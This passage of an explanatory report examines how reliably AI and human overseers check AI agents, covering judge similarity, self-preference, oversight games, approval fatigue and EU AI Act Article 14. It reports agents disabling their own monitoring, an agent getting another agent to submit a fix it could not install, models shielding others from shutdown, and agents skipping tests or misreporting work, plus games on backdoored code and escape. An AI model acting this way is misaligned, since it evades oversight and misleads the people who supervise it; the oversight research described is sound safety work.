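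Finally, the agents must not be able to change the overseer. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened their own monitoring. It had no satisfying explanation yet, and concluded that it needed to make the monitoring harder to disable. Claude Code's approver has rules against switching off logs and editing the agent's own permissions, but a rule that a model has to interpret gives weaker protection than a system the agent can't reach.

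Access to other agents also matters. Anthropic has an agent that investigates faults and is allowed to write a fix but not install it. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent on Slack, without anyone telling it to, and asked that agent to submit the fix. A human reviewer stopped the change. Clinton concluded that a company should limit what agents can access and do, and not rely on their instructions or on what it believes a model is capable of. Each agent at Anthropic now has its own identity with as few permissions as its job allows, and the company logs the messages agents send each other.

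## Experiments on how reliable AI overseers are

Limiting what agents can access reduces the damage when an AI overseer misses a problem. How often an overseer misses problems depends largely on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks and whether it is capable enough to judge that agent's work. Researchers have tested both factors, mostly by having one model, called a judge, grade another's answers. A judge does much the same job as an AI reviewer.

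### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose agents make serious errors in 100 of 10,000 tasks. An independent reviewer that catches 80% of the errors leaves 20. If the reviewer instead shares some of the agents' misconceptions and can't detect half of the errors, it catches 80% of the other 50, which is 40, and leaves 60.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps:

| Reviewers, each catching 80% of the errors it can see | Errors left if the reviewers are independent | Errors left if all are blind to the same half |
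|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 60 |
| Two | 4 | 52 |
| Three | 1 | 50 |

The company might not notice the difference. If it tests the reviewer on past errors that a similar model found, the test will contain none of the errors that both models miss. The reviewer will then score 80%, although it actually catches 40% of errors.

These numbers are invented, and real overseers presumably fall somewhere between the two columns. Where they fall depends on how much different models' mistakes overlap.

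### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

Simply counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match 82% of the time by chance. For two models that are each right half the time, the figure is 50%.

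Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A result of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would. A result of 1 means they always agree, and a negative result means they agree less often than chance.

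The formula comes from earlier work on image recognition, which counted two models as agreeing whenever both were wrong, even if they gave different answers. Goel and colleagues count only matching answers as agreement. They also use the probability a model gives to each option, so that a slight preference for an answer counts differently from near certainty.

If two models are each right on 80% of questions with five options, and the probabilities are ignored, then by chance both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option in a quarter of the cases where both are wrong, or 1% of all questions, so the expected agreement is 65%. If they actually give the same answer to 79% of the questions, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) = 0.4.

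### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues used this measure to test nine judges on the work of 39 models. The models answered about 8,700 hard questions from 14 fields, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate each model was and how similar it was to each judge. The judges marked the written answers right or wrong, using only their own knowledge.

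One judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, however, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. If the small model's written answers were no more accurate than its multiple-choice ones, the judge accepted at least half of its wrong answers.

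All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This is partly because better models give better answers and also resemble good judges more closely. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlations were still substantial, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. The effect was greater for small judges.

Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves, but there may be a simpler explanation. A judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, even if it has no preference for models like itself. The lenient AI manager in Project Vend ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, but these results suggest that a manager running on another company's model could have had some of the same blind spots.

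Similarity also matters when one model trains another, as in the problem Anthropic's automated researchers worked on. Goel and colleagues had small models label training examples for larger ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models improved from 75.1% to 82.5% on average, surpassing their teachers' average of 79.2%. They gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the teacher's, apparently because the teacher's labels then gave them information they lacked.

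### Shared mistakes in more capable models

Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so the problem may not go away as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

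The researchers worry because, as models improve, people find it harder to spot their mistakes and rely more on AI overseers, which increasingly make the same mistakes as the models they oversee.

More capable models also make fewer mistakes, though. Suppose a new generation of agents makes 40 serious errors in 10,000 tasks instead of 100, but the reviewer is now blind to three quarters of them. It catches eight of the other ten, leaving 32. That is about half the 60 left in the earlier case, even though the reviewer's catch rate has fallen from 40% to 20%. A company would therefore be wrong to take the lower error count as proof of good review.

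The study used open models available by early 2025 and compared them on multiple-choice questions, so it provides little direct evidence about agents that work for hours. It also found only a correlation between similarity and lenient marking. Showing that similarity causes the leniency would require making a model less like its judge without making it worse, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

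Later work supports this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with two cheaper, faster models that different vendors sell for making decisions. All of them used a written standard to score work that human raters had also scored. The AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters. Their errors stayed correlated when the researchers switched to more advanced versions, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes. Passing cases from one judge to another therefore improved the results only slightly.

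Some of those apparent errors may not be failures of judgement. The human raters sometimes disagreed with one another, and they may have followed conventions that the written standard left out. The AI judges also tended not to award top marks. The data can't separate these explanations. If unwritten conventions were the main cause, a company could fix much of the problem by writing them down, just as stating the limits of a task greatly improved the approvers in coding agents.

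Models can also share a bias unrelated to knowledge. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, most of the twelve judges preferred the longer of two responses more often than people did. Replacing one of those judges with another would probably not remove the bias.

### Models that prefer their own work

A model asked to choose between its own draft and an employee's might pick its own even when the employee's is better. Researchers call this bias self-preference.

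Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model that picks its own answer may be right to do so. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by comparing answers of equal quality. (This is not the Yang team that tested approvers in coding agents.) Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models scored every answer out of ten. The researchers kept pairs of answers that scored within 0.25 points of each other and counted how often each model chose its own. They then subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that did not involve the model's own answers.

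They also excluded any model that couldn't reliably tell a much better answer from a much worse one, since a model that chose at random would look unbiased. Among the remaining models, the more capable ones often showed no less self-preference, and sometimes showed more. Having a model compare answers on one quality at a time, instead of making an overall choice, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

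The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the gap the researchers allowed within a pair, so many of the answers paired as equal probably weren't. This would make a model look biased only if its own answers tended to be better in ways the scores didn't reflect.

*PRIMEAPE* compares judges with people instead. It measures how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the same figure for unrelated judges. Suppose people prefer a model's responses in 50% of comparisons, a judge from the same family prefers them in 60%, and unrelated judges prefer them in 56%. Self-preference then accounts for four points of the ten-point gap between the related judge and people, so a company that switched to an unrelated judge would still have a six-point gap.

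Hiding the author's name may not stop an AI evaluator from favouring its own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, researchers trained models to become better or worse at recognising their own text, and the models' preference for that text rose or fell with that ability. Swapping the author labels on two texts also reversed some models' preferences, so names still had some influence.

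*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports a small comparison in which a Qwen model and a Llama model each judged the same 200 trials for whether an agent had openly identified an error. The two judges agreed on 92.5% of the trials. The Qwen judge was more generous in 14 of the 15 disagreements, and seven of the 15 concerned work by the same Qwen model, although that work made up only a fifth of the trials. Using a second judge therefore exposed some possible leniency, but it could not expose cases in which both judges were wrong.

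An overseer might also recognise a problem but fail to act on it. A 2026 study found that models sometimes shielded other models from shutdown.

### Oversight as a contest

An overseer with entirely different blind spots could still be too weak for the job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a failure from an earlier round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens to finish. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A model that misreads its own experiment might well accept the same mistake from another agent.

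Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well an overseer can do against a more capable model by treating oversight as a game. One model tries to get something past the overseer, and the overseer tries to stop it. The researchers rated the players with the Elo system used in chess, in which the chance that the overseer wins is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_overseer) ÷ 400))

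Each *R* is a player's rating in that game. Players with equal ratings each win half the time. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins about 9% of games.

The researchers measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for one. Each model also had two ratings for every game, one as overseer and one as opponent.

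The researchers expected a model's skill at a game to depend on its general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, the model can't play at all, and small improvements in ability make no difference. Above that minimum, its skill rises in a straight line as its ability increases. Eventually it plays as well as anyone can, and more ability doesn't help, as in noughts and crosses. Models playing a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

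Engels and colleagues then used four games that resemble oversight more closely. For each, they estimated how often the overseer would succeed against an opponent whose general rating was 400 points higher.

| Game | The overseer's task | Which side gained more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players find a hidden opponent among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
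| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two models argue | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | Overseer | 9.4% |

With a 400-point gap, the overseer in Debate did little better than a judge tossing a coin, who would be right half the time. The results in the other games were much lower, but a player acting at random would almost never win those games.

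Engels and colleagues calculated these percentages by fitting lines to the ratings and extending them, not by counting games won. This matters particularly for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest opponents hardly won more than half of their games against the weakest overseers. The 10% figure therefore seems to depend on extending the lines to more capable models than the researchers tested.

How much each side gains from greater general ability may be more useful to know than the percentages. In Debate and Wargames, opponents gained almost nothing, while overseers improved. In Backdoor Code, opponents improved much faster, mainly because they produced more flaws that worked. Among the working flaws, those from stronger models were no harder to detect. Engels and colleagues recommend oversight methods in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more than its opponent as models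 improve.

### Chains in which each model oversees a stronger one

People may be able to use a weak model to oversee a much stronger one through a chain in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. Each gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each step.

Whether a chain helps depends on how much advantage the overseer has when both sides are equally capable. The table uses the Elo formula with a total gap of 400 points, divided equally between the steps. It assumes each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides.

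| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

If the overseer has no advantage, adding steps only adds chances to fail. If it has a large advantage, dividing the gap into steps helps at first, but too many steps lower the chance of success again. Engels and colleagues found the same general pattern across a much wider range of cases, including some where a chain improved the odds considerably.

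The estimates of 9.4% to 51.7% for the four games already assume the best number of steps, so building a longer chain would not raise them. They fall further when the final model is more than 400 points ahead.

A developer would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all of them succeed falls below half by the seventh attempt. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring how often attempts occur as well as how often they fail, because a developer may be able to reduce both.

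### Why the games may mislead

In every game, the researchers instructed the opponent to beat the overseer. Most agents aren't trying to do that most of the time, so an overseer success rate of 9.4% doesn't mean that an AI overseer would miss 91% of the problems in ordinary work. Claude Code's approver caught 83% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test, probably in part because those agents weren't trying to hide anything. The games are a better guide to what could happen if a capable agent tried to beat its overseer.

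Playing a part is also different from pursuing a goal. In Wargames, a third model narrated events and decided whether the AI had escaped. More capable opponents did not win more often, and models of all abilities used similar strategies. Perhaps greater ability doesn't help with escaping, but the narrator may also have failed to reward good plans.

Other simplifications could make the estimates too pessimistic or too optimistic. The deliberate flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people, while real ones can be spread across many files. In Debate, the two models argued against each other as instructed, but models might instead cooperate to mislead the judge. A company also has sandboxes, spending caps and staff who can stop a run, which the games mostly leave out.

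Engels and colleagues tested each step separately and assumed that the steps were independent. If an early overseer misses a problem and later overseers tend to miss the same kind of problem, the chain could do worse than the product of the steps' success rates suggests. The study doesn't show how much worse, because it compares overseers by strength and doesn't measure whether they make the same mistakes.

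The models in these games date from early 2025 or before. Newer models are far more capable on both sides, and the old results don't show which side has gained more. The most useful follow-up would repeat the games with current models trained to misbehave, which is a more realistic test than telling a model to misbehave.

### Different models, checkable tasks and spot checks

A company that relies on AI overseers can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that one model doesn't have to be the only check on another. The company can use models from different developers, give agents work that a program can check, and have people inspect a sample. All three should help, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

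Using a different model as the judge is the most tested approach, but the results have been only modest. A judge from another family avoids direct self-preference, and in *The Self-Correction Illusion* such a judge was stricter about a Qwen model's work. But Goel and colleagues found that models from different developers make overlapping mistakes, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that even a different kind of judge from a different vendor made many of the same errors. A company choosing a second model should therefore test whether the two make different mistakes on its own tasks, using the similarity measure or something like it. This requires tasks with known correct answers.

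Tasks that a program can check offer a better solution, because the result of verifying a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. But most checks cover only part of what matters. In Backdoor Code, a flaw had to pass the program's original tests to succeed, so a company that relied on those tests alone would have accepted every successful flaw. Anthropic's automated researchers likewise found ways to score well without solving the problem. None of the experiments on judges measured how much adding an automatic check reduces the errors that an AI reviewer misses.

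Human checks are expensive, so companies use samples. Yang, Hu and colleagues paid $77.81 for models to score their 2,000 answers, and estimated that human scoring would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that AI graders can diverge from experts, particularly in specialised scientific fields and safety-critical work. Qualified people are also scarce in those fields.

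Checking a random sample catches few rare mistakes, as with Claude Code's approver, and is also a poor way to discover a blind spot. In the reviewer example, suppose people check 500 of the 10,000 tasks and recognise every error they see. If the AI reviewer with the blind spot left 60 errors, they will find and remove only three on average. If the independent reviewer left 20, they will find one on average. The company couldn't confidently tell the two reviewers apart from such small numbers. About a third of samples would contain no errors under the independent reviewer, and about one in twenty would contain none under the reviewer with the blind spot.

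Planting errors, as Anthropic's staff do with their AI reviewers, gives a clearer answer. If people add 50 known errors to the work, the independent reviewer should catch about 40 and the other about 20. This works only if the planted errors resemble the ones the reviewer misses, so people who know the work should write at least some of them. If a similar model writes them all, it could leave out the same kinds of mistakes that the reviewer misses.

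## What supervising agents does to the people who do it

Spot checks and planted errors help only if people can recognise a mistake. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens this ability ("oversight degrades the overseer"). This is a position paper that argues from earlier research and reports no new experiment, and some steps in its argument have much better support than others.

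### How oversight could wear people down

The argument begins with the information an overseer has. An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, then asks the overseer to approve or reject one small piece. To answer well, the overseer would have to remember the plan, know what the agent has already done and foresee what the next step will cause, usually while trying to do their own work. Mitchell and colleagues think current products do little to help with any of this.

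When people get frequent approval requests and most are harmless, they get used to agreeing and eventually stop reading them. Researchers call this approval fatigue. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view.

Over a longer period, people who supervise agents lose skills. A programmer who leaves the coding to agents gets less practice at spotting problems in code, and someone who learned the job with agents may never have become good at it.

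The last step is a feedback loop, because companies use people's approvals to evaluate agents and sometimes to train them. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward agents for sounding confident, which would make later requests even easier to approve without thinking.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of this goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discusses people who ran automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the system and take over when it failed. But the operator is out of practice by then, and taking over requires more skill than usual because something unusual has gone wrong.

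Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also saw a problem that more attention would not fix. A company installs an automatic system because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. She also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations would not have. Anthropic's shift away from junior hires raises the same worry.

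The comparison with agents is useful but imperfect. A user can usually pause a coding agent and often undo its work, but a pilot can't pause an aircraft in flight to work out what went wrong. The half-hour limit applies to displays on which little happens, so it fits someone watching a single agent run for an hour better than someone answering dozens of requests.

### Which steps researchers have tested on agents

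Direct evidence shows that people often have too little information to judge an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31 the approval request did not give them enough information (a few reports fall under both). For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is inside to run.

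Developers cope by taking shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Others, according to Mitchell and colleagues, took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

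People also miss deliberate sabotage. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted. Even when a monitor showed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. This shows that people are poor overseers, but not that working with agents made them so, because they might have missed the same sabotage in a colleague's code.

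The best evidence on approval fatigue comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Even early in a session, however, the testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the problem. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where one group that had to approve actions as they came up allowed 40% of those that overstepped the task. The difference between the studies suggests that the task and the wording of the request strongly affect what people allow.

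The evidence for lasting loss of skill is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into older automation, studies of chatbots and people's own accounts. One chatbot study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but that isn't the same as losing a skill. Direct studies of supervision have mostly been too short to show whether supervisors lose skills. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), for example, studied 19 experienced developers in 40-minute sessions. A proper test would assign some people to work with agents and others to work without them for months, then compare how well the two groups find faults.

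Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop only a potential one. Each part is plausible, and other research has found that people prefer models that flatter them, but nobody has shown the whole loop operating in an agent product.

### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked at what goes wrong from the user's side. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI tools, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts that described a failure, and 6,623 separate failures within them. The researchers sorted these into 23 categories in seven groups:

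| Kind of failure | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting time or money, or stopping too early | 29.0% | An agent keeps running without making progress |
| Ignoring instructions or the agreed plan | 26.8% | A user approves a plan and the agent does something else |
| Giving a false account | 17.3% | An agent reports that it updated 15 files but missed one |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | An agent asked for advice rewrites the text |
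| Flattery, overconfidence and similar faults | 6.8% | An agent gives a wrong answer with complete confidence |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | An agent reveals customers' names and reservation times |
| Meeting the target but missing the point | 1.9% | An agent gets tests to pass by skipping them |

In several of these examples, the agent finished the job. The tests passed in one and the text was rewritten in another, so a company that counted completed tasks could record both as successes. Mittal and colleagues also cite a study in which users regretted delegating when an agent exceeded its authority, even if they rated the result as successful. But Mittal and colleagues deliberately left out cases where an agent wasn't capable of the task, so their study can't show how often agents finish a task but fail in this way.

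Departures from the expected course made up 11.5% of the failures. Developers who approve a plan and then stop checking the work would miss these. Only 42 of the 6,623 failures involved an agent delegating badly, for example by starting needless subagents or giving them too many permissions. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because users can't complain about a subagent they haven't noticed.

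The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, who read short scenarios and rated five categories of failure. Users generally expected the categories they rated more serious to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Getting round security controls, which they rated the most serious, was one example. The researchers did not test whether users would notice the failures, and each category had only 14 to 17 ratings.

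Users who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than users who only thought it plausible did. They may have learned how to deal with it. But users who didn't notice a failure when it happened would report no experience of it, so the experienced group leaves them out.

The Reddit figures measure complaints, and people complain about what annoys them enough to write a post. How often each category appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with the share of survey participants who had experienced it. For example, 13 of the 16 participants had encountered excessive flattery or apology, which made up only 1.3% of the failures on Reddit. The sample also leans towards programmers, and the classifier missed about a third of the failures in the posts used to check it.

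Asking people to remember failures didn't work well either. Only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure at the start of the survey, although the scenarios later reminded them of many more. A company that only asks its staff whether their agents behave well will probably get an overly positive answer.

### What changes with experience

People may not learn to supervise agents the way they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine only returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks permission to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt.

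In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval more often than beginners did, but they also interrupted 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. They may have grown careless about approvals, or switched from checking each step to watching the work as a whole.

The increase in interruptions is evidence against pure carelessness, but The Decoder interprets it as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. If their turns were twice as long, interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute. Users supplied missing technical context or corrected something in only 32% of interruptions. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. If these proportions also held for experienced users, they supplied context or corrections in only about 3% of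 turns.

The two groups may also have differed from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Anthropic points out that such users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's settings at the time started everyone on manual approval.

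Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better agents need less correction, but people may also have been checking less. The same caveat applies to OpenAI's figures on unaided work.

Both explanations can be true. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. People catch so few dangerous commands when they approve each one that they may lose little protection by stopping. But they gain protection only if they watch the agent as it works. Researchers could test whether they do by planting errors in the sessions of new and experienced users and counting how many each group catches.

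### How many agents one person can supervise

In the earlier example of waiting agents, one person could keep three of them busy, with six minutes of work between three-minute replies. More generally, if an agent works for *w* minutes and each reply takes *r* minutes, the limit is:

number of agents = (*w* + *r*) ÷ *r*

If the agents worked for 27 minutes at a time, the same person could keep ten busy. Replying in one minute would raise the original figure from three to seven, but a person can do that just by reading less carefully. The formula therefore gives the number of agents someone can keep busy, which may be well above the number they can supervise properly.

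Most people seem to manage only a few agents at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who often ran several coding sessions at the same time. Most ran two to four, most commonly three, though one sometimes handed small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, which uses a software vendor's own data, found that most companies ran two agents in parallel and 2.5% used a "fleet".

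Boston Consulting Group's survey of 1,488 full-time American workers seems to point to a similar limit. Respondents felt more productive with up to three AI tools and less productive with four or more (Fortune, 2026). But the tools weren't necessarily agents, and feeling productive is a poor measure of actual productivity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the AI users had felt mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond their capacity. The Decoder reports that workers with heavy oversight duties also reported 19% more information overload. Demanding jobs may involve both more AI and more fatigue, so the survey can't establish that oversight caused the fatigue.

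In an experiment by Long and colleagues, sixteen developers worked through two matched sets of six small coding jobs, one set with their usual tools and the other with a planning tool and a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention.

| Measure | Usual tools | With the dashboard and planner |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak number of agents | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Number of agents they felt able to supervise | 2.56 | 4.00 |
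| Jobs completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Developers who finished all six jobs | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

Better tools can evidently raise the limit, at least for jobs that take about 15 minutes in total. But the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The experiment measured how much they finished. A company would also need to know how many mistakes people miss when they supervise two, four or ten agents.

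Lead agents make it hard to count how many agents a person supervises. Someone who instructs one lead agent with 50 subagents could be counted as supervising one agent or 51. METR (2026), which estimated time savings from the records of seven of its staff, notes that a message from an agent starting another session can look just like one a person typed. A spot check of 100 messages found no obvious mix-ups, but the problem will presumably grow as agents start more agents.

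### Fewer and better requests

Sending reviewers fewer approval requests should help if each request uses up some of their attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired, and finds that sending more actions for approval can make the system less safe. The result is calculated from a model rather than observed in real reviewers, so it doesn't show how many requests are too many.

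The catch rates from Anthropic's experiment give a rough idea of the benefit. If agents make 500 requests a day and ten are dangerous, a tired reviewer who catches 5% of the dangerous ones stops one every two days. If a program instead picks out 20 requests, including eight of the dangerous ones, and a fresher reviewer catches 17% of those eight, the reviewer stops about 1.4 a day. That is nearly three times as many, but more than eight of the ten still get through, including the two that no person reviews.

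Improving requests may therefore matter more than reducing their number. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that a request could state which files a command will change and whether the user can undo it. Companies could also have people review plans or finished batches of work, since users reject plans much more often than single actions. Too much detail would bring back the original problem.

### A short list of actions for people

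Another option is to require a person's approval only for the most dangerous actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists flagging irreversible actions as one alternative to approving every step. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, someone overseeing 1,000 calls would get about eight approval requests, few enough to consider each carefully.

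Deciding what goes on the list is hard. In the study of user-written policies, rules that people wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking them at the time. Only 16 people in that comparison wrote rules, so the true gap could be from about 10 to 40 points. Still, the result suggests that users struggle to foresee what an agent might do. Specialists who know which systems the agent can reach would probably write a better list.

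Even a good list can miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. For example, sharing a folder may be harmless unless an agent has already copied the payroll into it.

### Practice without AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues similarly want overseers to sometimes do the underlying work without AI. Half a day a week is 10% of working hours, which seems reasonable if agents bring anything like the gains their makers report.

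Nobody has yet shown how much writing code by hand would help people who supervise agents. It keeps up the skill of writing code, but finding a fault in 2,000 lines that an agent wrote is a somewhat different skill. People probably need to practise that too, and be told afterwards what they missed. Many of METR's developers were also reluctant to do tasks without AI, even when paid.

Bainbridge observed that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at dealing with failures. But a company whose agents rarely fail will be tempted to cut that training.

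### Planted errors

Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether reviewers, human or AI, are paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues propose treating a missed error as a sign that a human reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's experiment shows that the test can be safe, since approving the planted request never ran anything dangerous.

Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Some distrust of agents is healthy, but reviewers who expect a trap in every file would lose much of the time agents save.

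A company should therefore plant only a few errors and be careful about judging individuals by them. If each reviewer gets five a month, a good reviewer who catches 80% will miss at least two in about one month out of four, and a poor reviewer who catches half will find four or five in about one month out of five. Ten reviewers would get 50 planted errors a month, which gives a much better idea of how the team is doing.

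Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results in performance reviews. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. The paper also suggests using AI "guardian agents" to watch for signs that human oversight is failing.

A reviewer may also miss errors because the company rewards speed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping targets that discourage careful review and barring people from approving work they benefit from. Companies may accept these changes less readily than breaks or training, because many of them adopted agents to increase output.

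## Laws and proposals on human oversight of agents that run other agents

Laws could make companies oversee their agents even when doing so slows the work. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of some AI systems, but its article on oversight doesn't mention AI systems that supervise others. Singapore's government and researchers at Google DeepMind have addressed that case more directly, but their publications aren't binding.

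### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page specifies "natural persons", so an AI system can't be the overseer, although a person could use one as a tool.

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as selecting job applicants and deciding who can get a loan. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Most coding agents belong to neither group. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the requirements, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to another online copy of *Article 14*.

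Suppose an employer receives 5,000 job applications. A lead agent divides them among fifty subagents, which read 100 each, and then sends a recruiter a shortlist of 60 applicants with a summary. The recruiter reads nothing else. The table compares this arrangement with the five things an overseer must be able to do under Article 14.

| An overseer must be able to | A recruiter who sees only the shortlist |
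|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it for faults | Can't see how any subagent judged its 100 applications |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI | Can do this, with some training |
| Interpret the output correctly | Can judge the 60 on the list, but not the 4,940 left out |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Can discard the list, but can't restore an applicant they have never heard of |
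| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Can't, because the work has finished |

A system that showed the recruiter only the final report would therefore probably not satisfy Article 14. This isn't certain, because the article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". No court has had to interpret the article, since it doesn't apply yet.

But the article requires that people be able to oversee the system, not that they approve each decision. If the vendor added a live view of every subagent's decisions, a way to search the rejected applicants and a button that stopped all 51 agents, the system might comply even if the recruiter rarely used them. The button would have to stop every agent because subagents could carry on after the lead agent stopped. The requirement to stop in a "safe state" presumably also rules out stopping when only half the rejection emails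 have been sent.

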